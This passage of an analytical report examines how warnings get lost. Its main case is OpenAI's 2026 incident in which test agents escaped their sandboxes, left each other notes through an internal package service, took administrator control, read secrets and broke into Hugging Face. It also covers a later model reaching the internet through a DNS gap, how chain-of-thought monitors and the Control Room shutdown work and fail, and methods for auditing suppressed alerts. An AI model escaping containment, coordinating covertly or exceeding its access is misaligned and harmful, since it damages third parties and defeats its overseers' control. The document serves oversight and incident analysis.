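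After the shooting, Canadian ministers warned of regulation if OpenAI did not change its practices. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

OpenAI is also asking the California court to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed. There are good reasons not to publish them in full, but a judge or an independent reviewer could compare them with the 2025 criteria in private. OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will not show whether the messages met those criteria, because it covers only the second half of 2026.

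## OpenAI's research alerts of May to September 2026

When a warning concerns OpenAI's own AI agents, its staff can stop the activity themselves, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case only the police could have visited the user. Between May and September 2026, OpenAI's staff repeatedly had to decide whether to stop their agents' activity.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

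The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service OpenAI ran internally, and in May they began using it to leave each other notes. OpenAI calls these notes the message board. The table lists the signals in OpenAI's technical report on the incident and one signal from September.

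| Signal | Source | Decision | Time until OpenAI intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team's observation | None reported | About 40 days |
| 27 June | Alert about network activity | Let the evaluation continue | 8 days |
| 5 July | Alert after an outage | Rebuild Artifactory, then resume testing | Same day |
| 19 July | Alert about account activity | Stop the evaluation | 5.5 hours |
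| 20 September | Alert about a model in training | Stop the run | About 2.5 hours |

### What a team saw in May

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. In its account, OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told. Either the team did not report what it had seen, or its report never reached the leaders who handled the incident in July.

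The delay may also have affected what the agents learned. The model most responsible for the July break-in was trained while agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common as training went on. OpenAI believes agents learned this from exercises in which they were supposed to cooperate, so closing the message board in May might not have prevented it, though it would have left them one less place to practise.

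### The alert that staff explained and set aside

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

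This alert was correct, and no filter or queue had lost it. People had investigated it and found its source. The warning failed at triage, when staff decided what to do about activity they knew was real.

OpenAI has not published the reasons for letting the evaluation continue. A hacking test can be expected to set off security alerts, as the hired testers did at the Illinois computing centre. If earlier evaluations had produced many harmless port sweeps, the decision could have seemed routine.

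However, that explanation does not cover the message board. OpenAI intended these agents to work separately, so their notes to each other broke the conditions of the test even if the notes did no damage. The notes also made the results less useful, because a score achieved with help from other agents does not show what one agent can do alone. Staff therefore had a good reason to stop the run even if they saw no security risk.

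The responders also seem to have missed how much access the agents had gained. On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI's report first mentions responders finding evidence of this takeover in July. On 29 June the agents began running their own code inside Artifactory, and their activity continued until the service failed late on 4 July.

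### A security incident without its history

An alert on 5 July led responders to open a security incident. They found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The company blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

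The response to the compromised server was quick, but the agents' behaviour was a separate problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen agents using it in May.

Less than two days after the rebuild, agents regained internet access, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had also set up a new message board. Anyone who knew that supposedly isolated agents had spent weeks sharing ways around their restrictions would have expected them to try again, but a leader who knew only about the compromised server could reasonably have concluded that closing the flaw had solved the problem.

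Reports of a talk OpenAI gave in August suggest that it knew more in early July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the messages then and removed the agents' ability to post them. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the message board and believed it had fixed the problem. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published three weeks later, says the board was cleared as a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory. The accounts are compatible if responders saw the messages but the leaders in charge did not learn of them or understand what they meant.

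Different people held different parts of the evidence:

- The team in May knew that agents were communicating and reaching the internet.
- The responders in June knew that agents were using Artifactory to get to other parts of the network.
- The leaders in July knew that someone had taken control of Artifactory.

Software that adds up weak signals might not have connected these facts either. In the system Canale tested, a risk score halves every six hours, so a score from May would have fallen almost to zero by late June. Someone needed to keep a case open and add each new observation to it.

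OpenAI judged its own response slightly differently in two documents published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post that they "should" have. Not For Private Gain (2026), which argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for the incident, stresses that employees made safety decisions throughout, including how quickly to resume testing. The restart on 7 July supports this criticism. OpenAI already had the evidence for waiting, so better detection alone would not have prevented the restart.

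### The alert that led to the shutdown

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests to the system that manages accounts and permissions. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping its active runs at 17:37. By the next day they had blocked new runs.

During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The agents also took control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

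The alert came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after the main break-in had ended, and had no direct connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were affected. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, and that an OpenAI server's address had appeared in its investigation.

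OpenAI might therefore have learned of its role later if the agents had left its systems alone. But Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI and might have worked this out itself.

Stopping ExploitGym left at least one version of the research models behind the attack in use. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models. They then found the remaining version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

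### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI reports no alert of its own for 8 to 13 July, when the agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face. Its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. In June, by contrast, staff had received an alert and set it aside.

OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on its internal coding agents and many of its largest training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. It had also switched off some safeguards for the evaluations, because a safeguard that blocks hacking would make a model seem less capable than it is. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the record, which uses computing power but does not lower the model's score unless someone acts on its alerts.

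OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had deployed by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timeline makes this plausible. OpenAI dates the first confirmed exposure of Hugging Face's internal data to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By then, the agents had been back on the internet for about three days and using the new message board for about two and a half. On 9 July, one of them had broken into an application on another company's cloud and written "Bingo arbitrary code execution in Modal sandbox!" A monitor looking for unauthorised access should have detected the break-in.

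But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for these kinds of behaviour. Testing it on the same incident is therefore weak evidence of how well the July version would have worked, or how well the improved version would handle something new. Canale's system, for example, did far worse on types of attack added after it was tuned.

The monitor's false alarm rate is also uncertain. ExploitGym tasks require agents to break into software, so even a well-behaved agent may write at length about exploits. OpenAI's claim would be more informative if it included the share of ordinary ExploitGym runs that the same monitor flags.

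Outside investigators did not check the claim. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, mostly spent studying what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were outside their scope, and they did not see the company's technical report before publication.

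IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the agents went from controlling one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An early page giving a day's notice would have been enough only if staff had stopped the run instead of letting it continue as they had in June.

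### Pausing unless the alert is false

In August OpenAI introduced a rule for the most severe alerts. If the people it pages cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how its monitors raise an alert. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower, more capable systems. These examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to respond. A run could continue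 for about an hour after detection even if everyone followed the procedure.

The rule reverses the default of 27 June, when an evaluation continued unless staff thought they needed to stop it. Staff now have to pause an evaluation unless they can rule out a real problem.

The new rule also changes what responders must decide. In June, they confirmed that the port sweep was real and found out which agents were responsible, then judged that the run could continue. The new rule, as written, makes no exception for activity that is real but seems tolerable. Staff could still avoid a pause by calling an alert false because hacking is the purpose of the test, so OpenAI needs to define a false positive precisely.

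Requiring staff to be nearly certain that an alert is false before work continues makes sense if a needless pause does much less harm than an uncontrolled breach. Under Chowdhury and Tanvir's formula, if a breach is 100 times as harmful, staff should pause when the probability that the alert is real exceeds about 1%. Half an hour of investigation will often leave more doubt than that. OpenAI can restart most paused runs later, but it cannot undo the theft of another company's data.

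The rule might not have applied in June, because it covers only alerts with the highest severity rating, and a port sweep might have received a lower one. OpenAI is developing a more detailed scale that will include attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the responders found in June. The planned procedure also covers problems that employees notice themselves, as the team did in May, and specifies who can stop work or approve a restart.

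### What the rule costs

The expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing it now monitors, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unclear. This computing power goes to finding problems, and OpenAI would use it even if staff never paused a run.

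The 30-minute rule also interrupts harmless work. Suppose the system raises 20 of the most severe alerts in a month and one is real. If responders can clear 15 of the 19 false alerts within half an hour, they will pause four harmless runs along with the harmful one. That may be worthwhile, but a researcher who loses a day's work to each pause will want fewer alerts to reach the top level.

OpenAI could meet that demand by improving the monitor or by narrowing its definition of "most severe". A narrower definition would reduce interruptions immediately, but correct warnings could fall below the level that requires a pause. Frequent false pages could also make responders quicker to dismiss the next one, as Axelsson feared for security officers. OpenAI would have to track the alerts just below the top level, as well as the number of pauses, to notice either problem.

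OpenAI also suspended some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Those delays came from a wider effort to secure its research systems, so they should not be attributed to the 30-minute rule.

### The run of 20 September

A month after OpenAI announced the rule, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question.

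According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, so the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

The quick alert is better evidence that the monitor works than OpenAI's claim about July, because OpenAI could not have tuned the monitor on an incident that had not yet happened. But it is only one success, and the incident resembled the July case because a model had again found a way onto the internet.

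The response was much weaker. If this alert had the highest severity, staff should have paused the run within half an hour of the page unless they could show it was false. They stopped the run about two hours after that deadline. An acknowledgement shows that somebody saw the page, but that person may not have investigated it or had the authority to stop the run.

TechSpot does not report why the automatic shutdown failed or what the responders did in the meantime. They may have believed the software had already stopped the run. If so, the automatic safeguard made the human one less reliable, much as Uber's test driver paid less attention to a car that usually drove itself without trouble. Responders can avoid this mistake by checking that a model has stopped producing output, instead of relying on a message that a shutdown has begun.

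The delay was still less than half as long as on 19 July, when responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In response to the September incident, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models while it fixed and tested its safeguards. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

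### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system of the same name for tracking and stopping research jobs such as training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitor that detects a serious problem sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

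Monitors can also trigger a stop without waiting for a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI set out these measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. With an automatic trigger, the September run could have ended less than 16 minutes after the behaviour began. If responders had used their full half hour before triggering the stop, the run would have ended about 46 minutes after the behaviour began. Control Room alone would have changed nothing in June, because the staff who understood the alert had decided to let the run continue.

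Control Room also stops work by default when it cannot confirm that the work should continue. If it fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until service returns. An agent therefore cannot keep running by disabling Control Room, but an ordinary fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. Engineers facing such an outage would have a strong reason to build a bypass, which could also keep a dangerous run going.

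## How to audit for suppressed warnings

An organisation can use a six-step audit to search for correct warnings it has lost. It maps the stages, logs every decision, samples the closed alerts, sends known harmful cases through the system, reruns stored alerts without a particular filter, and traces known harms back to any alerts about them. The map and the log come first because the other steps depend on them.

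### Mapping the stages

The auditors begin by listing every stage that can drop, merge, delay or downgrade an alert, and the person responsible for it. For a typical monitoring system the list might look like this:

| Stage | How it can lose a correct alert | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rule | An exclusion cancels the match | Rule maintainers |
| Deduplication | The event joins an alert that someone has closed | Platform engineers |
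| Severity rating | A low rating keeps the alert out of the queue | Monitoring team |
| Filter or triage model | The software closes the alert | Machine-learning team |
| Queue | Nobody reads the alert in time | Shift supervisor |
| Review | The reviewer closes the alert | Head of review |
| Delivery | The message goes to an address that nobody watches | Team that receives it |

If a stage has no owner, the auditors have already found a problem, because nobody will notice when its settings go out of date.

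Design documents are a poor basis for the map because staff change settings and improvise. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts facing a constant stream of low-value alerts start to use blanket suppression rules and to skim by severity. No official diagram includes those habits, so auditors should interview the analysts and inspect the live configuration. Siemens' *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014), a guide to an industrial standard, recommends regularly comparing the running system with an approved master copy. In its example, someone has changed an alarm limit from 10.0 to 99.99, which could easily stop the alarm from ever sounding.

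### Logging every decision

Each alert needs an identifier that stays with it from the monitor to the final decision. Every stage then adds a log entry with the time, the decision, the person or program that made it, the reason, and the version of the rule or model in use. If engineers later discover a fault in version 14 of a filter, they can list every alert that version closed. When deduplication combines several alerts, the log has to keep all their identifiers, or it will look as if the later alerts were never raised.

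With such a log, auditors can check that the numbers balance at each stage:

alerts in = alerts passed on + alerts closed + alerts merged + alerts waiting

The filter in the worked example receives about 10,009 alerts a day, passes on 206 and closes 9,803. If its log accounted for only 9,700 closures, 103 alerts would be missing and the auditors would know which stage to examine. But matching totals cannot show that the filter closed the right alerts, because the 9,803 closures include the 2.7 true alerts it wrongly closes each day.

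When records don't share identifiers, even a simple question about how they relate can be hard to answer. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), which regulated safety in the oil and gas industry, asked companies which maintenance jobs had resulted from their alarm reviews. Most companies answered by searching their maintenance records for the word "alarm", according to PSA's *Ansvar, kompetanse og vedlikehold av alarmhåndteringssystemer i kontrollrom* (2022).

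### Sampling closed alerts

About one in 3,600 of the alerts that the filter closes is true. An auditor who checks 100 closed alerts a day at random will find a true one about every 36 days. The reviewers in the example have time for only 44 checks a day, so reaching 100 would require extra staff. At 44 checks a day, they would find a true alert about every 82 days.

A long run of checks that finds no true alerts is weaker evidence than it seems. If n random checks of closed alerts find none that were true, the share that were true could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the share is p, the probability that n checks all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

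After 300 clean checks, up to 1% of closed alerts could still be true. In the example, 1% would be 98 true alerts a day, about ten times as many as the monitor raises, so 300 checks are too few to be useful. To rule out a filter that loses 30% of true alerts, the auditor would need about 10,900 clean checks, which would take 109 days at 100 a day. By the same rule, Canale's finding that a triage model erased none of 25 attacks is consistent with a loss rate of up to about 12%.

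Auditors can find suppressed warnings much faster by concentrating on closed alerts that the monitor scored as serious. If 500 of the 9,803 closed alerts had high scores, and these included 2.0 of the 2.7 true ones, auditors could cover about 74% of the true alerts by reviewing about 5% of the closed ones.

| Monitor's score | Closed per day | True alerts among them | Checked per day | Closed alerts represented by each check |
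|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 2.0 | 80 | 6.25 |
| Low | 9,303 | 0.7 | 20 | 465 |

The same 100 daily checks now find a true alert about every three days instead of every 36. But the auditor has to weight the results, as in prevalence sampling. In 100 days the checks should find about 32 true alerts in the high group. Each represents 6.25 closed alerts, so the auditor estimates 200 lost alerts, or two a day. Without the weights, the auditor would take 32 true alerts in 10,000 checks to mean a loss of 31 a day, more than three times the number of true alerts that exist.

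This method measures the low-scoring group poorly. The auditor will probably find no true alerts in 2,000 checks there, but by the rule of three the group could still contain up to 14 a day. Finding even one would add 465 to the estimated 100-day total and more than triple it. Auditors should keep checking some low-scoring alerts and pool the results over a long period, because any type of harm that the monitor consistently underrates will be in that group.

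Auditors should sample alerts using a score from a stage before the filter. If they instead choose alerts on which the filter had low confidence, they will seldom see the ones it wrongly closed with high confidence.

All these figures hold only if the auditor recognises every true alert they check. An auditor who missed 30% of true alerts, like the radiologists described earlier, would need about 15,600 clean checks instead of 10,900. Auditors can estimate their own miss rate by having a colleague mix known true alerts into the sample. They should also read each alert without seeing how the filter classified it, because that might influence their judgement.

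### Sending known harmful cases through the chain

Seeded tests produce results sooner, because every case is harmful and the auditors know it in advance. They put the cases in before the monitor, so the test covers the whole chain, and use the log to see where each one ends up. Imagine that 100 seeded cases have these outcomes:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Monitor did not flag the case | 12 |
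| Deduplication merged it into a closed alert | 3 |
| Filter closed it | 13 |
| Reviewer closed it | 2 |
| Alert reached someone who could act | 70 |

The estimated end-to-end survival is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%. Halving that interval would take about 400 cases. A better detector could recover at most 12 of the 30 lost cases, because the other 18 were lost to suppression. The filter closed only 13 cases, so a change to 10 or 16 in the next test would be weak evidence that its behavior had changed.

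How quickly the seeded cases are sent affects the result. The worked example has ten harmful sessions a day, so seeding 100 cases in one day would make harmful sessions 11 times as common, and reviewers may miss a smaller share of them when they are common. Similar cases sent close together may also merge. Sending one case a day avoids both problems, but the test then takes over three months.

The system must not be able to recognise the cases as tests. If every seeded session came from an account created that morning, a filter could respond to the account's age and appear to detect the harm. Canale checked its simulated attacks for such shortcuts by measuring how well various details separated them from harmless events, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Identifiers scored 0.50, record format 0.61, record timing 0.63 and record content 0.72. Auditors can run the same check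 on their own cases before using them.

Seeded cases may also not resemble real ones, which is a harder problem. People write tests for the harms they have thought of, and the engineers who tuned the filters have probably thought of the same ones. The test can therefore overstate how well the system handles new kinds of harm, on which Canale's system did much worse. The range of 60% to 78% allows for chance in a sample of similar cases, but not for differences between seeded and real cases. Auditors can reduce those differences by asking outsiders who have not seen the rules to write some of the cases. They can also report results separately for each type of harm, since a combined figure depends on the mix of cases as much as on the system.

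Somebody must also stop a seeded alert before it leads to a police visit or shuts down real work. One person outside the review team can keep a list of the tests and step in after the final decision. Frequent testing also carries a risk, because reviewers who often learn that a frightening alert was a test may start to assume that the next one is too.

### Replaying stored alerts without one filter

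In a replay, engineers rerun stored alerts through the chain with one stage switched off and see which additional alerts reach the end. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a chemical engineering guide, recommends a similar test before changing alarm settings, in which engineers apply the proposed settings to the past month's or year's alarms and see how the system would have performed.

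Replay measures how many alerts a filter removes, but people still have to work out which removals were mistakes. In the worked example, replaying 30 days without the filter would let through about 294,000 more alerts, including 81 true ones. Reading them all would defeat the purpose of the filter. It is more practical to replay alerts already known to be true, from confirmed incidents and earlier seeded tests, and count how many each stage drops.

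Switching off one stage at a time can miss alerts that two stages would each remove. If an exclusion and a severity limit both block the same alert, switching off either one still leaves it blocked, so each stage appears harmless. Engineers have to switch off both to see the alert. Ten stages make 45 pairs, so it is sensible to start with stages that use the same evidence.

Deduplication and running risk scores depend on earlier events, so engineers must replay the events in their original order. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so they need to run it several times. Every stage should use the staff lists and rule versions from the time of the alert. If an employee has since left the company, for example, a replay with today's staff list will treat the person's old logins as suspicious.

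Exclusions inside detection rules need a different method because they leave no alert to replay. Engineers have to rerun the rule on the raw events without its exclusion. This is straightforward for Sigma rules of the kind that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied, because each rule tests one record at a time and keeps no state between records. Its text alone therefore determines whether a stored record would have raised an alert.

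### Tracing back from known harms

The last step starts with a harm discovered without the monitor, such as through a customer's complaint or a police report. The auditors search the log for any alert about the same account, computer or session, including merged and low-priority alerts, and find out what happened to each. If there is no alert, they check whether the monitor was running and whether an exclusion applied. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in led back this way to the port sweep of 27 June and the observation in May.

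Such a search can reveal types of harm that nobody thought to seed. But like the employee reports at OpenAI, it mostly covers harms that are easy to notice, so the share of known harms that had an alert will probably overstate recall.

The auditors should also find out what else the responsible rule closed, so that they can compare deleting the rule with narrowing it. Suppose an exclusion hid one attack and 50,000 harmless events in the same year. Deleting the exclusion would bring back nearly 140 false alerts a day, whereas narrowing it might reveal the attack and still hide most of the harmless events.

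If an audit traces only a few lost warnings, the result is hard to interpret. Companies told PSA that they had recorded few incidents directly related to their alarm systems, though operators did overlook alarms, especially when many arrived at once. Few warnings may have been lost, or incident investigators may not have asked about earlier alarms.

### How process plants control suppression

Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms have more experience of regulating suppression than AI companies do. Their alarms alert control-room operators when a pressure, temperature or piece of equipment needs attention. In 2009 the International Society of Automation (ISA) published ISA-18.2, a standard for managing these alarms. The international standard IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (current edition 2022), is adapted from it.

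The standards accept that operators need some suppression. In September 2022, a vapour cloud ignited at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two employees. Chemistry World reports that more than 3,700 alarms sounded in the 12 hours before the fire and delayed the operators' responses to critical ones. That is an average of about 51 alarms every ten minutes. ISA-18.2 sets a target average of one or two every ten minutes, with no more than ten in any ten-minute period.

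Siemens describes the three kinds of suppression that ISA-18.2 allows:

| Kind | What happens | Safeguard | Closest equivalent in software monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | An operator temporarily hides an alarm | The alarm returns after a set time | Muting an alert |
| Suppression by design | The system hides an alarm under stated plant conditions | Engineers review and approve the logic | An exclusion in a rule |
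| Out of service | Staff disable an alarm for repair or testing | Staff record the reason and test the alarm before restoring it | Switching off a rule |

A low-flow alarm is a good candidate for suppression by design when operators have deliberately stopped the pump, because low flow is then normal. The alarm can work again as soon as the pump starts. Most exclusions in security rules are not tied to a condition like this, so they continue to apply even after the original reason for them is gone.

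The system must be able to list every alarm that is shelved or out of service. It should also record who changed a setting, when, and the old and new values. The target for suppression outside the approved methods is zero. IEC 62682 also covers shelving records, alarm reviews at shift changes, and periodic audits. It has separate provisions for shelving or disabling "highly managed" alarms, which plants control more strictly than other alarms.

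Some of these practices are legal duties. eCFR's *Control room management*, a US federal rule in force in August 2026, applies to pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids. At least once a month, operators must identify safety-related points in the system that have inhibited alarms, have produced false alarms, or are no longer being read by the control system. They must also identify points where a manually entered value has replaced the real reading for longer than the work required. At least once a year, they must check that alarm limits are correct and that controllers have enough time to respond. They must fix the deficiencies they find and keep records for inspectors.

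An AI company or security team could produce a similar monthly list of every exclusion, muted alert and disabled monitor that affects detection of a serious harm, with the age of each and the reason for it. The list would be easy to generate from a good decision log, and most of the work would be dealing with entries that nobody could justify.

### What inspectors found

Norwegian inspections show that companies often fail to follow the standards. PSA audited 54 control rooms in 2021, covering most of the country's offshore facilities and onshore plants. IEC 62682 requires a time limit and a recorded reason when an operator suppresses an alarm by hand. Some sites allowed this with no time limit, and it was unclear whether they managed the risk. Some could not count the alarms their operators had suppressed by hand, because their software did not separate those from alarms suppressed by design.

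Training materials mentioned suppression but gave no detailed criteria for it. PSA suggested that operators might be learning the principles from one another, which would make it hard to ensure that the total number of hidden alarms was safe.

Companies had also loosened the targets for alarms that stay active for over 24 hours. IEC 62682 recommends no more than five such alarms, and EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, recommends no more than ten. Companies' own limits often allowed 20 at the third priority level and 100 at the fourth, and PSA saw no analysis that justified the difference. Some targets are hard to meet, however. In a survey cited in EEMUA 191, nearly half of 37 operator consoles met the target for normal operation, but only two kept alarms below ten in the first ten minutes of a disturbance.

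More than half of the sites had installed or upgraded their control-room displays in the previous three or four years, but PSA found no connection between the age of a system and how well the site dealt with its alarms. Some software reported that a plant had been in a disturbed state more than 80% of the time for months, which suggested to PSA that nobody was acting on the reports. An AI company could likewise build a complete decision log and never use it.

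More recent inspections found similar failures. Havtil (2026), the regulator formerly called PSA, found that operators at Johan Sverdrup, an oil field run by Equinor, received too many new alarms to process in time. A 2023 audit had already criticised the field's alarm systems, and Equinor had not corrected the fault as it had said it would. Havtil ordered the company to reduce the alarm rate by 31 August 2027, almost four years after the earlier report.

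There is less evidence on whether following the standards prevents accidents. PSA judged that suppression by design would reduce alarms in both normal and disturbed operation, but it was auditing compliance and did not compare accident rates. The Toledo fire shows that too many alarms can contribute to deaths, but it does not show how well a particular standard works. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the refinery's new owner now measures alarm floods daily and monthly and reviews each case where a console exceeds a set limit.

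CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) asks ISA to add targets to ISA-18.2 for individual alarm floods, including how long each lasts and how many alarms it contains. ISA has told CSB that it intends to make the change. The standard's target of less than 1% of the time in flood would, on its own, allow a single flood of about seven hours in a month. Security teams that report only a monthly average of unread alerts could likewise miss a night when many went unread.

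### Exclusions that expire

An expiry date would keep exclusions from staying in place for years by default, but renewing one has to take more than clicking a button. Equinor had permission to depart temporarily from alarm requirements at another field, Martin Linge, and told the regulator, Havtil, that it would resolve the matter in 2023. Havtil found that the company had since extended the permission five times, to 15 December 2026.

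A fixed maximum can keep an exclusion from being extended indefinitely. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List*, a help page for water-management software, explains that operators can extend the time an alarm stays hidden, but the maximum still runs from when they first hid it. A team that needs an exclusion beyond the maximum should have to approve it again as a permanent change, with evidence from a replay of what the exclusion has been removing.

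Expiry dates create work, since a company with 1,000 exclusions that each last a year has to review about 20 a week. If nobody does, either the noise returns or staff renew everything unread. Longer periods for low-risk exclusions would help. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving priority to exclusions that are broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. In their study, 64% of the exclusions that depended on a program's file path could be satisfied by someone with no special access who chose the right filename. Another 33% required permission to write to a protected folder. An exclusion for any program called "backup.exe" should therefore be reviewed before one for a particular program in a protected system folder.

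### Severe alerts that software may not close

A company can require that a person, not software, close any alert on a short list of severe ones and record why. Canale's policy for high-risk alerts works this way, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule goes further by making a pause the default.

The list must be short enough for people to read. Reviewers in the worked example have time for 44 more alerts a day, so the list could include only about 0.4% of the monitor's alerts without displacing others. Siemens reports a recommendation that no more than 5% of a plant's alarms should have high priority. One operator can manage 150 to 300 alarms a day under ISA-18.2, so at most 15 of them would be high priority. In the example, 5% would be 500 alerts a day, twice what the reviewers can read in total.

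Because this safeguard depends on the severity rating, auditors should take extra samples from just below the cut-off and record every change to the definition of "severe".

### A separate route to a person

The monitor can also send its most serious alerts directly to a person through a channel that doesn't depend on the usual filters, queue or servers. IEC provides for an independent display for safety-related alarms. Such a channel protects against ordinary faults as well as bad filtering. Some Norwegian companies told PSA that their control-room screens had lost contact with the control system after faulty software updates or network problems. A separate channel also helps if an intruder takes over the main system, provided the two don't share passwords.

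A separate channel is another system to maintain and watch. PSA found that operators on some platforms had to handle several alarm systems, and that those for marine equipment seemed to lack good tools for tracking alarms. If two channels send the same warning, each recipient may also assume that the other is handling it. The separate channel should therefore carry few alerts, with one named person responsible for each, and undergo regular seeded tests.

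Employees need a similar route for problems they notice themselves. With one, the OpenAI team that saw agents using the message board in May would have had a way to reach someone who could stop the agents.

### Auditors who do not tune the filters

The people who tune a filter usually have to keep the queue manageable, so they look better when the filter closes more alerts. They also tend to share the filter's built-in assumptions. Someone else should therefore choose the samples, keep the list of seeded cases and report the audit results to a manager who can order changes.

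PSA's findings support involving a second group. Control-room staff regularly reviewed alarms, which works well for repeating alarms but less well for faults in the system's design. The onshore staff responsible for the systems did not seem to do a similar review. PSA thought this might explain why more sites had trouble with long-standing alarms than with the rate of new ones.

Independent auditors know less about normal activity and will mistake some of it for harm, as an outsider might have with the undocumented scanner at the Illinois computing centre. They can reduce these mistakes by recording their own verdicts first and then asking the filter's owners to explain any disagreements. They also need enough authority to get faults fixed. Inspectors at Johan Sverdrup were fully independent and identified the problem in 2023, but it was still there in 2026.

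### How long to keep closed alerts

Sampling, replay and tracing all need records of closed alerts, and nearly all of those records concern people who did nothing wrong. The filter in the worked example closes about 3.6 million alerts a year. If each record includes a private conversation, keeping them is a privacy risk, because someone could steal them or staff could search them for other purposes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as their stated purpose requires.

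One compromise is to keep the decision record for longer than the content. An entry with an identifier, score, reason and rule version takes little space and contains no conversation, although it can still be personal data if the identifier can be traced to a user. The company could keep the full content of all closed alerts for 30 days and keep a random 1% for a year. The long-term archive would then hold about 36,000 conversations instead of 3.6 million, and auditors could still use them to estimate how often the filter is wrong.

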